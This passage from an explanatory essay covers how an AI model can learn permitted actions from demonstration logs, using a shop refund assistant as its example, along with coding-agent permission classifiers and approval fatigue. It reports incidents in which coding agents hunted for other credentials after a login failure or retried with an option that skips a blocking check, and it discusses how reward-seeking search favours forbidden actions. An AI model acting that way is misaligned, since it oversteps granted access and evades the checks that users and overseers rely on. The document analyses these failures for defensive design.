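The developer therefore shouldn't take "completed" or "approved by the system" to mean "permitted". Reading 100 random entries would miss all three bad refunds about 73% of the time. Searching the whole log for refunds where the two card numbers differ would find all three, but only if the developer already knows the rule. Repetition isn't good evidence of permission either. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Fifty similar entries in the log might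 likewise come from one clerk's trick that was copied 49 times.

A developer who finds a violation should remove it from the demonstrations, including any that the assistant can look up while it works. Leaving it there marked as rejected is risky because many agents copied rejected cheats, although Vaid hasn't tested whether removal stops the spread. The violation can still be useful in a separate training set, with a label and an explanation of what was wrong.

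Throwing out the whole session could waste good material. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a model on 19,000 maths solutions that all ended in a wrong answer. The model did far better on a competition test than the standard instruction-tuned version and trailed a model trained on correct solutions by only 5% to 10%, apparently because many of the steps in the wrong solutions were sound. If a clerk handled a case well until the final refund, the developer can keep the earlier steps and correct the last one.

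The shop should also find out why the violation happened. Vaid's agents couldn't pass the tests honestly, and staff may have used a different card because the original one had expired and the software rejected it. If the shop deletes those refunds, the assistant has no example of what to do about an expired card, so the shop needs to add one, such as a case where staff pass the refund to the manager.

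## Choosing the rule for actions nobody demonstrated

Even after the shop has removed the bad refunds from its log and added an example for expired cards, customers will ask for things that no example covers, so the assistant needs a rule for these requests. Under a *permissive default*, it does anything there is no evidence against, such as splitting a refund between two cards or exporting the customer list. Under a *restrictive default*, it declines any request, including these two, unless there is evidence that the action is allowed.

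### The case for permission

In a liberal legal system, people may do whatever the law doesn't forbid. One reason is that a list of everything people may do would never be finished. Similarly, the shop might have 30 prohibitions, but its permitted actions include every polite sentence the assistant could write to a customer, and almost none of those sentences are in the log.

The restrictive default can apply only to broad kinds of action. Taken literally, it would forbid a refund of $37.12 if the log contained only refunds of $37.11 and $37.13. The developer has to decide that these are all the same kind of action and that a split refund is a different kind, because the log doesn't contain that classification.

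In *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, the philosophers Gaus and Nichols (2017) call the permissive default *natural liberty*. They argue that moral systems with this default are better suited to open, changing societies, because people can explore new circumstances without first finding a rule that allows it. If the shop starts selling gift subscriptions, a permissive assistant can cancel one on the first day, while a restrictive assistant has to wait until somebody demonstrates how.

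*How not to argue for the presumption of liberty* criticises a different argument of Gaus's, which relies on a thought experiment by Stanley Benn. It argues that the thought experiment shows at most that if a story makes one moral concern the only relevant one, there is a presumption in favour of that concern. This objection does not defeat the argument about exploration, because that argument appeals to benefits. But the argument then holds only where the benefits of trying new things outweigh the harm from the violations that result.

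### The case for restriction

Computer security has long favoured the opposite default. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder recommended *fail-safe defaults*, under which a system refuses access unless it finds a condition that grants it. They credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. They argue that the designers of a large system will fail to think some cases through. With a list of permissions, such a mistake usually locks out someone who should have access, and that person soon reports it. A mistake in a list of exclusions lets in someone who should be locked out, and it may go unnoticed because everything seems to work.

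The same difference would appear in the shop. If the developer forgets to put split refunds on a list of allowed actions, a customer who is refused one will probably complain within a week. If the developer instead uses a list of forbidden actions and forgets to include exporting the customer list, the export succeeds, and the shop may not find out until its customers start getting advertisements from another company. The first mistake is also easier to correct, because a manager can issue the refund the next day, but nobody can recall a copied customer list.

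Both points have exceptions. Customers complain only when they know what they are entitled to, so an assistant could wrongly refuse a little-known benefit for years. A refusal can also become permanent if the return deadline passes while the customer waits. Saltzer and Schroeder present their principles as warnings of possible trouble, not as absolute rules.

### What a missing entry means

Database designers face a similar choice about missing information. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) contrasts two ways of answering questions. Under the *closed-world assumption*, a fact that can't be proved from the database counts as false. Under the *open-world assumption*, it stays unknown. The closed-world assumption suits an airline's timetable because the airline enters every flight, so if no direct flight between two cities is listed, there isn't one. It would be dangerous for a hospital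 to assume that a blank allergy field means the patient has no allergies.

The closed-world assumption can lead to either default, because unlisted actions are forbidden if the list contains every permitted action and permitted if it contains every prohibition. The shop's log is neither kind of list, so the assistant doesn't know whether the shop allows split refunds. It can use a default to decide how to act without knowing.

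Legal philosophers make a related distinction between *strong* permission, where a rule expressly allows an action, and *weak* permission, where no rule forbids it. Staff have strong permission to split refunds if the shop's written policy says they may, and weak permission if nobody has ever mentioned split refunds. The difference matters when the rules change. If the owner later bans "unusual refunds", the ban would end a weak permission to split them, but it would conflict with a written one, and someone would have to decide whether the policy or the ban prevails.

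Nobody can tell from a log whether staff did something because the policy allows it or because no manager had thought about it yet, even if they did it 50 times.

### What people infer from a few rules

People who learn rules from examples also adopt a default. Shaun Nichols and Gerald Gaus designed experiments to find out which one, and Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues repeated the basic design with 80 adults in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (2023). The participants read about a farm with a red, a blue, a yellow and a green barn, where the rule book for mice has only two rules. Half of them read that mice are allowed to visit the red and yellow barns, and the other half read that mice are forbidden to visit them. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, how permissible and how forbidden it was for a mouse to visit the green barn. Another 40 adults read that mice *must* visit the red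 and yellow barns.

| The two rules | Green barn permissible (average) | Green barn forbidden (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 1.93 | 5.02 |
| Prohibitions | 5.74 | 1.52 |
| Obligations | 4.02 | 2.68 |

Adults who saw only permissions thought everything else was forbidden, and those who saw only prohibitions thought everything else was permitted. Those who saw obligations leaned towards permission, though their average rating for "permissible" was not significantly above the middle of the scale.

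Gaus and Nichols had found a less even pattern at first. In two of their early experiments, with 114 and 49 participants, people who learned prohibitions inferred natural liberty, but the answers of people who learned permissions didn't differ significantly from chance. In a later experiment with 93 participants, the two groups clearly disagreed. A third group, which learned both kinds of rule, answered much more like the prohibition group than the permission group. In *Unspoken Rules* (2018), Nichols and Gaus again found this bias towards liberty, but people were less likely to assume that an action was allowed if it might cause harm.

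Stegall and colleagues also tested 103 children aged 4 to 6, out of a planned 120. Of the children who learned prohibitions, 25 of 35 said it was okay to visit the green barn. Of those who learned permissions, 23 of 34 said it wasn't, a result just short of statistical significance. The children differed from the adults on obligations. After learning that mice have to go into the red and yellow barns, 23 of 33 thought the green barn was off limits.

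Nichols and Gaus explain the adults' answers by proposing that learners assume a teacher knows the rules and chooses the most informative examples. On a farm where most barns are open, such a teacher would mention the closed ones. Some participants gave this reason, writing that if the green barn were off limits, there would have been a rule about it.

This reasoning doesn't carry over well to the shop's log, because the 1,000 actions in it depended on what customers happened to ask for. Nobody chose them to teach anything, so a person who reads the log as a list of permissions has weak grounds for concluding that everything else is forbidden. Unlike the log, the mice's rule book was complete, because the story was explicit that it had only two rules. The inference would be sounder if the owner wrote 20 examples specifically to show where the limits are.

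The experiments also suggest a danger in written instructions. An owner who gives an assistant five prohibitions may unintentionally lead any human reader to assume that everything else is allowed. It is safer to state explicitly whether unlisted actions are allowed.

### The costs of permitting, refusing and asking

Suppose a violation costs the shop 1,000, a needless refusal costs 1, and a question to the manager costs 0.1. The units could be dollars. If $p$ is the share of undemonstrated actions that are forbidden, and the manager always answers correctly, the expected costs per action are

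$$\text{permit: } 1000p, \qquad \text{refuse: } 1-p, \qquad \text{ask: } 0.1.$$

Permitting is cheaper than refusing only if $1000p < 1-p$, which means that fewer than 1 in 1,001 undemonstrated actions are forbidden.

| Share forbidden | Permit | Refuse | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 95% | 950 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

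Asking is cheapest whenever the share is between 0.01% and 90%. The shop can't learn this share from its log, but a rough guess is enough because the range is so wide.

The result depends on the manager's answers, however. If the manager stops only a share $q$ of the forbidden actions, and never blocks a permitted one, asking costs

$$0.1 + 1000p(1-q).$$

When 1% of actions are forbidden, asking has a lower expected loss than refusing only if the manager stops more than 91% of the forbidden actions. If the manager stops half of them, asking has an expected loss of 5.1, about five times that of refusing everything.

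### How the search for reward selects forbidden actions

These calculations assume that the assistant comes across undemonstrated actions at random. An assistant that looks for the most rewarding action doesn't.

Suppose the shop's software accepts 1,000 commands that never appear in the log, and 10 of them are forbidden. Most of the other 990 do nothing for a customer, which is why staff never used them. Several of the forbidden ones, such as skipping the receipt check, would close cases faster, but staff avoided them because of the rules. When the assistant searches for a faster way to close a case, it might find eight useful commands that nobody demonstrated, five of them forbidden. Forbidden commands would then make up 63% of the undemonstrated commands the assistant has a reason to use, even though they make up only 1% of all undemonstrated commands.

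More generally, suppose the search is $k$ times as likely to choose any given forbidden action as any given permitted one. The forbidden share among the assistant's choices is then

$$\frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}.$$

If $p$ is 1% and $k$ is 100, about half of the chosen actions are forbidden, and the expected loss from permitting them rises from 10 to about 500. If only 1 in 10,000 undemonstrated actions is forbidden, permitting a random one has a much lower expected loss than refusing it, but the same search still raises the forbidden share to about 1%.

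If staff already did everything in the best permitted way, any action that earned more would have to break a rule, as in the lemma that Zhang and colleagues use to infer constraints. Real staff overlook some permitted improvements, so the share of higher-earning actions that break a rule would be lower. But a stronger search will find more of the rewarding violations, and the permissive default allows any that nobody has listed.

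Limiting a quantilizer's search also limits how often it chooses forbidden actions. With a three-bit limit, it can choose any action at most eight times as often as it would by sampling at random from the same distribution. If 1% of the actions it samples from are forbidden, then at most 8% of its choices will be.

The analogy with species distribution modelling fails here. If a map wrongly marks a cold hillside as suitable for cane toads, no toad moves there as a result, so a map that is wrong about 2% of places stays wrong about 2% of the places where toads might turn up. But an assistant that uses a learned boundary to choose its actions tends to choose rewarding actions that the boundary wrongly permits. A similar problem can arise in ecology when conservationists release a rare moth at the ten sites with the highest scores, because they will probably pick some sites that the model overrates.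 That problem is milder because they choose the sites only once, while the assistant chooses actions for every customer.

Real agents do something like this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two incidents in which Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software, looked for another way to proceed after the ordinary one failed. In one, the agent began searching configuration files for other credentials after a login error. In the other, a check blocked a software release, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

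*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains a similar problem with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Because Codex is trained to complete the user's task, it is under pressure to treat an approval requirement as one more obstacle. Neither company reports how much more often its agent chooses forbidden actions than a random choice would, so $k$ remains unknown.

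### Permission settings in coding agents

A coding agent can run almost any command on its user's computer, so its developers must choose a default for an enormous number of actions. Anthropic and OpenAI both list some actions as allowed and others as forbidden, and their agents ask for approval before taking many of the rest.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes settings that roughly match the three options in the cost calculation. In manual mode, the agent asks before most edits and commands. In "dontAsk" mode, it refuses any action it would otherwise ask about, so it can only take harmless actions, such as reading project files, and actions the user has approved in advance. In "bypassPermissions" mode, it can do nearly everything. In all three modes, the agent can't take actions on the user's deny list.

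The default in current versions is auto mode, in which a second AI model, the *classifier*, takes over most of the approving. With some exceptions, Claude Code decides in this order:

1. If the user has written a rule that covers the action, the rule applies.
2. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder go ahead.
3. The classifier judges nearly everything else.

The classifier has a long list of actions to block, including mass deletion of stored data, sending sensitive data outside the company, and changes to systems that customers are using. It also has a list of routine actions to allow, such as installing software the project already lists as a requirement. For the dangerous actions, it requires something close to strong permission. For example, a *force push* can overwrite a project's shared history, and a user who tells Claude "you can force-push" hasn't authorized one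 until they name the branch. An approval normally covers only one action.

By default, Codex runs in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment where it can work on a project without reaching the rest of the computer or the internet. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it normally needs approval to edit files outside the project or use the network. When users turn on its network filter, Codex can reach only the sites they have allowed, and a ban overrides any permission. For its own employees, OpenAI allows expected sites, blocks unwanted ones, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This policy treats a lack of evidence as a separate category, much as the open-world assumption does.

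Users can hand these approvals to a second agent, called Auto-review. Its policy is to allow low-risk and medium-risk actions unless a rule blocks them, allow high-risk actions only with sufficient authorisation from the user, and always refuse critical-risk actions. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run. Claude Code similarly refuses an action when its classifier gives no verdict. Both are fail-safe defaults in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense.

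Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 inside the sandbox. Auto-review judged the other 720 and denied seven. If only those seven were forbidden, the forbidden share was 0.07% of all actions but about 1% of those reviewed. With the shop's costs, permitting all 10,000 would be slightly cheaper than refusing them all, while permitting the 720 would cost ten times as much as refusing them. The true shares may be higher, since the reviewer can miss violations and doesn't check actions inside the sandbox.

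Both agents also limit repeated attempts. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and Codex stops after repeated denials. Without such a limit, an agent could keep varying its request until the reviewer made a mistake. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of being wrongly approved, the chance of at least one approval would be 27% after three attempts and 88% after 20.

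### Approval fatigue

Asking works only if someone reads the question. Saltzer and Schroeder listed ease of use among their principles so that people would apply protections routinely and correctly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests. That rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless.

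Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. One request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

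In the shop's calculation with 1% of actions forbidden, if the manager caught 13.6% of the forbidden actions, the cost of asking would be 8.7, almost as much as permitting everything. If a reviewer caught 89%, the cost would fall to 1.2, still slightly more than refusing everything. The testers weren't protecting their own projects, so a shop manager might well be more careful. But the testers also got worse as the number of requests grew, and their lack of a personal stake wouldn't explain that.

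In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed change hasn't agreed to a force push.

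People who are asked too many questions may also switch to a permissive setting. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had approved every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program. A strict rule that people switch off in this way protects them less than a moderate one they keep. Anthropic's auto mode disregards such broad approvals.

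People seem to look more closely at larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Some of this difference is probably because a plan contains more to disagree with. Even so, the refund assistant would do better to ask the manager once whether to refund $150 to each of two cards and close the case than to ask about every step.

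### Grading actions by stakes and reversibility

Anthropic lets edits inside the project folder skip the classifier partly because programmers keep earlier versions of their files, so they can review an edit and undo it. OpenAI's reviewer instead grades actions by risk. Reversibility is easier to check, because someone can test whether the undo works, but it doesn't measure the harm done in the meantime. The shop could lose thousands of dollars in the minute it takes to correct a wrong price on its website, so it should consider both reversibility and risk.

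The expected-loss calculation shows where the grades might begin and end. Suppose again that 1% of undemonstrated actions are forbidden and that the manager, when asked, stops half of the violations. Using invented values, let the loss be 1 for a needless refusal and 0.1 for a question. Permitting then has the lowest expected loss if the loss from a violation is below 20, asking has the lowest between 20 and 178, and refusing has the lowest above 178.

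| Undemonstrated action | Can the shop undo it? | Cost if forbidden | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a note to an order | Yes | 1 | Permit |
| Splitting a refund between two cards | Only if the customer pays it back | 50 | Ask the manager |
| Exporting the customer list | No | 1,000 | Refuse unless the owner has expressly approved that export |

The grade has to depend on the action's effect in the circumstances, because the same command can be harmless or disastrous. Before Claude runs a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether any exists and passes the answer to the classifier. The shop's assistant would likewise have to check who would receive an order history before emailing it.

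Small actions can also add up. A $5 credit belongs in the top row, but 1,000 of them together don't, so the shop needs a daily limit on the total as well as a grade for each credit.

Here too, an assistant that searches for reward will favour useful actions that were graded too leniently. An action that nobody has graded should therefore get the strictest grade. Similarly, if Claude Code's classifier can't determine which folder a command would delete, it blocks the command until the user names the folder or Claude writes out its exact location. When the shop installs a new program, the assistant shouldn't use any of the program's commands until someone has worked out what they do.

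## Testing without violations, and deciding which ones to label

Before the shop lets its refund assistant handle real cards, it needs to know how often the assistant would break a rule. A developer might hold back 200 of the 1,000 logged actions, train on the other 800, and count how many of the 200 the assistant accepts. All 200 are permitted, so the test can measure false prohibitions but not false permissions, and an assistant that accepts everything would get a perfect score.

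### Why a perfect classifier can score 0.55

The developer could instead check whether a classifier ranks the held-back actions above random commands. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a random positive outranks a random negative. With true negatives, a perfect classifier scores 1.

Random commands aren't true negatives, because the shop permits some share $a$ of them. Suppose a perfect classifier compares a logged action with a random command. With probability $1-a$ the command is forbidden, and the logged action scores higher. With probability $a$ the command is permitted too. If the log is a fair sample of permitted actions, neither has an advantage, and the logged action comes out ahead half the time. The highest possible AUC is therefore

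$$(1-a) + \frac{a}{2} = 1 - \frac{a}{2}.$$

If the shop permits 90% of commands, a perfect classifier scores 0.55, and a developer who expects a score near 1 will probably discard it.

By the same reasoning, a classifier whose AUC against real violations is $A$ will score $a/2 + (1-a)A$ against random commands. A developer who knows $a$ can convert the score back. If $a$ is 0.9, a measured 0.53 means a true AUC of 0.8. But the conversion divides by $1-a$, or 0.1, which multiplies any chance error by ten. With 200 held-back actions and 10,000 commands, the standard error is about 0.02 before conversion and 0.2 after, so the test could easily fail to distinguish this classifier from guessing.

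A score well above 0.55 would be a warning. If the permitted share really is 90%, the classifier can only score 0.75 by recognising which permitted actions staff tend to log. Phillips and colleagues saw a similar effect in their uncorrected models, which scored higher than the corrected ones when tested against random points but lower when tested against real absences.

### Easy tests

True negatives remove this ceiling, but AUC can still be high because the negatives are easy to recognise. Lobo, Jiménez-Valverde and Real (2008), in *AUC*, give an example with 10 sites where a species lives and 90 where it doesn't. A model predicts the species at 20 sites, including all 10 where it lives. The predicted range is twice the real one, yet the model classifies 89% of the absences correctly, and its AUC would be considered outstanding.

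An assistant with the same results would accept 20 requests, half of them forbidden, and have an AUC of 0.94. If the developer added 900 absurd requests to the test, such as million-dollar refunds, and the assistant rejected them all, its AUC would rise to 0.995, but it would still accept the same ten forbidden requests.

Lobo and colleagues have other objections to AUC. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether the cut-off is in the right place. It gives both kinds of error equal weight, which makes little sense if an improper export costs the shop a thousand times as much as a needless refusal. An accurate model can also have a low AUC. If a species occupies 40% of sites in one half of a region and 60% in the other, a model that predicts exactly this has an AUC of 0.6. They suggest looking at the two error rates separately.

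The test cases may also be too similar to the training cases. *Paintings predict the distribution of species* (2018) modelled 509 European species using variables derived from paintings instead of climate and terrain. Most of these models scored well on the usual measures, and some scored better than models with real variables. Paintings have no effect on where species live, but neighbouring points in a painting tend to have similar colours, much as neighbouring places tend to have similar weather. A model can therefore learn which patches of colour contain sightings and do well at nearby test sites.

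Random splits make this worse, because they put neighbouring sites in both the training and test sets. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for Species Distribution Modeling* (2025) describes the usual remedy of holding out whole regions, ideally separated from the training regions by at least the distance over which sites resemble each other. On average, tests in distant areas were better at separating the real variables from the paintings. The paintings study still advises great caution with any of these scores.

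Suppose the log contains 40 refunds for a recalled toaster, all from one afternoon. A random split would put some of them in both the training and test sets, and a classifier could do well by recognising the toaster's product code. The developer can get a more accurate count of false prohibitions by holding out whole weeks, product lines or clerks instead, but still needs labelled violations to find false permissions.

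### Training on sightings and testing on surveys

Ecologists have run large tests with real absences. In *Novel methods improve prediction of species' distributions from occurrence data*, Elith, Graham and colleagues (2006) trained models on presence-only records of 226 species, the same data that Phillips and colleagues later used, and tested them on separate, planned surveys that also recorded absences. The modellers received the environmental conditions at the survey sites, but nobody looked at the survey results until the modelling was complete.

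Valavi, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive performance of presence-only species distribution models*, repeated the comparison with newer methods and 225 of the species.

| | 2006 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling approaches | 16 | 21 |
| Background points per region | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Lowest and highest AUC | 0.07 and 0.97 | 0.14 and 0.996 |
| Models with an AUC of about 0.75 or more | 40% | 42% |
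| Among the best | Boosted regression trees, Maxent, models that use other species' records | An average of five tuned models |
| Among the worst | Methods with no background sample, such as BIOCLIM | Random forest with default settings |

Presence-only records were enough to rank sites usefully for many species, but some models did worse than guessing. The average AUC in the 2006 study was 0.77 in Switzerland and only 0.58 in Canada, where the records are strongly biased. More records for a species didn't consistently help. Elith and colleagues explain that held-back sightings would have been a poor substitute for the surveys because they would have had the same biases as the training records.

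The share of good models barely changed over sixteen years of new methods. Valavi and colleagues suggest that the available records and variables limit accuracy. Settings still mattered a good deal. The average AUC of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, rose from 0.648 by default to 0.730, among the best, when each tree received as many background points as presences instead of the full unbalanced data.

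Some survey sites may have been close to training sites, which could favour flexible methods that fit the data tightly. However, in a follow-up, *SDM Spatial Validation*, Valavi, Elith and colleagues (2023) report that flexible methods also perform well on spatially separated test data. This is consistent with the cane toad results, in which flexible models failed in a warmer climate, because a distant site can still have conditions like those at the training sites.

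### A sealed set of verdicts

The shop can copy this design. Even if it trains the assistant only on permitted actions, it can keep a labelled set for testing:

1. Someone outside the project collects cases from everything the assistant could do, including near misses such as a refund to the wrong card.
2. The owner labels each case as permitted or forbidden, with all the details in view and without seeing the assistant's answer.
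3. The developer fixes the model, the cut-off and the default, and only then runs the test.
4. The shop counts false permissions and false prohibitions separately for each kind of action.
5. If the developer changes the assistant because of the results, the next test uses new cases.

A small test can show that an assistant is bad much more easily than it can show that one is good. If the assistant stops all 20 forbidden actions in a test, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is still 14%. It would have to stop 299 out of 299 to show, at the same confidence level, that it misses fewer than 1%. If 10% of random commands are forbidden, the owner would have to judge about 3,000 commands to find that many forbidden ones.

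If the owner labels random commands, mistaken "forbidden" labels can also outnumber correct ones. If 1% of commands are forbidden and the owner mislabels 5% of all commands, then in every hundred, about five permitted commands and one forbidden command will be labelled "forbidden". The shop needs a sample with more violations, so someone has to choose which commands to label.

### What a few verdicts add to a long log

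Choosing where to look distorts the results less when every case is labeled yes or no, because extra visits add absences as well as presences. Fithian and colleagues' method for combining a planned survey with biased records shows what a few labels can contribute. In their model, $\alpha$ sets the overall density of a species, $\gamma$ sets how much of it people record, and $\delta$ describes how recording varies with things like the distance to a road. Each species has its own $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, but all species share $\delta$, on the assumption that uneven recording comes from the habits of the observers.

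Uneven recording doesn't affect the survey, so we can use the survey to estimate $\alpha$, which we can't estimate from presence-only records. Comparing the survey with the records then gives $\gamma$ and $\delta$. Since $\delta$ is the same for every species, surveys of common trees help correct the records of a rare one. We can still make a good relative map for a species with no survey data of its own, but its overall level stays unknown because $\gamma$ varies between species. In these data, people seem to have put more effort into recording the rarer trees.

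Fithian and colleagues tested the method on whole blocks of land held out of the training data. The table gives the AUC for each of three species when the training data included 1,000 survey sites for that species. The last column is for the target-group method, which had no survey data.

| Species | Survey alone | Survey and its own records | Surveys and records of all 36 species | Target group, no survey |
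|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Eucalyptus deanei* | 0.811 | 0.855 | 0.906 | 0.894 |
| *Eucalyptus piperita* | 0.889 | 0.844 | 0.886 | 0.871 |
| *Corymbia maculata* | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.785 | 0.742 |

For *E. piperita*, adding the species' own biased records made the predictions worse, and pooling all the species reversed most of that decline. For 22 of the 23 species, the fully pooled model was within 0.01 of the best method. The target-group method came second overall, so a well-chosen background can get the ranking nearly right without any absence records. The survey is most useful for setting the overall level of the predictions.

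In the shop, the owner's verdicts can serve the same purpose as the survey. Suppose the owner would permit 80% of refund requests on both shifts, but the log contains refunds for 40% of daytime requests and 4% of night-time ones. A permitted refund is therefore ten times less likely to appear in the log at night. If the log shows store credit for 20% of daytime requests and 2% of night-time ones, the same correction suggests that store credit is equally acceptable on both shifts.

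But the owner can't tell from the refund verdicts whether the shop permits 20% of store-credit requests or all of them. To find out, the owner has to judge some store-credit requests too. The correction also assumes that the shifts differ in the same way for every kind of action. That would be false if managers issued store credit from their own terminal.

### Asking for informative demonstrations

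The shop can also learn more from permitted behaviour by choosing which tasks people demonstrate. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, do this for robots that have to avoid an unknown obstacle. Their method looks for points where a demonstrator's path presses against something invisible, and fits a statistical model that gives both an estimate of the obstacle's shape and the uncertainty at each point. It then repeats these steps:

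1. Draw several plausible shapes for the obstacle from the model.
2. On the edge of each shape, find the point where the model is least certain.
3. Choose a start and a goal so that the shortest permitted path between them would probably press against the obstacle near that point.
4. Record the new demonstration and update the model.

The learned model can be tested without anyone hitting the obstacle. Qiu and colleagues compared the method with choosing starts and goals at random, then checked whether the learned model classified thousands of random points correctly.

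| Simulated task | Misclassified, chosen tasks | Misclassified, random tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, first obstacle | 0.04% | 2.1% |
| Wheeled robot, second obstacle | 0% | 0.9% |
| Wheeled robot, third obstacle | 0.4% | 5.1% |
| Quadcopter | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The gain was smaller for a simple moving point and a box-shaped obstacle, where the error fell from 3.1% to 2.4%. The demonstrator in the simulations was a program that kept its path short, and the method was given that goal, but a clerk's aims are harder to write down.

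This idea suits a cap on refunds. Suppose the log shows that the largest refund a clerk completed alone was $150, and the smallest a clerk passed to the manager because of its size was $400. The shop can send in a test customer who asks for $275. If the clerk pays, the cap is at least $275, and if the clerk fetches the manager, it is lower. By halving the range each time, the shop can find a whole-dollar cap in eight visits, and the clerk takes only permitted actions throughout.

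To learn about exports, the shop would have to set up a task where an export helps, such as sending the newsletter. The method might not suggest this, because it is based on uncertainty and doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. A test on random points doesn't account for harm either, so it gives little weight to one disastrous command, which is a tiny part of everything the assistant can do.

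### Where labelled violations can come from

Staged tasks don't cover everything. The theorems on negative examples also show that a labelled violation can correct an overly permissive learner in a way that no permitted example can. The shop can get such labels without letting anyone harm a customer.

| Source | Cost | What it adds | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Low, since one sentence can label thousands of cases | Violations that nobody has tried | The wording is vague, or the rule is missing |
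| The owner's judgement of described cases | A minute or so per case | Unwritten habits and borderline cases | The description leaves out the decisive detail |
| Simulation with fake customers and cards | High at first, then low | The violations this assistant would attempt | Real banks and customers behave differently |
| Past incidents | The harm has already happened, but someone must investigate | Real circumstances and consequences | There are few, and the unnoticed ones are missing |

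Written rules should come first because they label many cases with little effort. For example, "Never send customer data outside the shop" labels every version of the export as forbidden. Simulation finds candidates, but the owner or a written rule still has to label them. In the simulation, the developer should replace the customer list with invented names so that a successful export harms nobody.

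Past incidents are realistic test cases, but they give a poor estimate of how often violations happen, because an incident file is presence-only data and contains mostly the kinds of violations that customers or auditors notice. There may also be too few incidents to estimate the miss rate precisely, as with the 52 real cases Anthropic used to test its classifier.

### An example with 100 labels

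The following plan is an illustration with invented numbers. The owner has time to judge 100 cases. In a simulated month, the assistant proposes 820 different actions that aren't in the log and that no written rule settles. The developer sorts them into three groups:

- **High-stakes** actions could do serious harm that nobody can undo, such as emailing a customer's order history to a courier.
- **Tempting** actions would close a case faster than staff do, such as skipping the receipt check.
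- **Novel** actions are the rest, such as putting a refund on a gift card.

An action that fits more than one description goes in the first group that applies. A standard rule from survey statistics then makes the number of labels for each group proportional to

$$N \times L \times \sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

where $N$ is the number of actions, $L$ is the loss if one of them is a violation, and $p$ is a guess at the share that is forbidden. The square root is largest when $p$ is 50%, where the owner's verdict is hardest to predict. This allocation gives the most precise estimate of the total loss from permitting everything.

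| Group | Actions | Loss from a violation | Guessed share forbidden | Result of the formula | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 20 | 1,000 | 50% | 10,000 | 20 |
| Tempting | 300 | 20 | 50% | 3,000 | 60 |
| Novel | 500 | 5 | 20% | 1,000 | 20 |

The formula would give 71 labels to the high-stakes group, which has only 20 actions, so the owner judges all 20. The other 80 labels go to the tempting and novel groups in a ratio of three to one. If the developer had picked 100 of the 820 actions at random, only two or three would have been high-stakes.

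The 20 high-stakes verdicts become explicit permissions and prohibitions, so the model doesn't have to generalise from them. The shop splits the labels for the other two groups evenly between training and the sealed test, which therefore has 30 tempting cases and 10 novel ones. Tempting actions make up three-eighths of these proposals but three-quarters of the test, so the developer has to weight the two groups by size to estimate an overall violation rate.

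If 15 of the 30 tempting test cases are forbidden and the assistant stops them all, it could still miss up to 18% of such actions in the future. So the shop should keep sending tempting actions to the manager until it has more labels.

The order of labelling matters as well, because an assistant that learns to avoid one violation may commit another, such as splitting a large refund into smaller ones. The owner should judge the 30 tempting training cases in three rounds of ten, with retraining and a new simulation after each round. The developer should draw the test cases last, from the final version's proposals.
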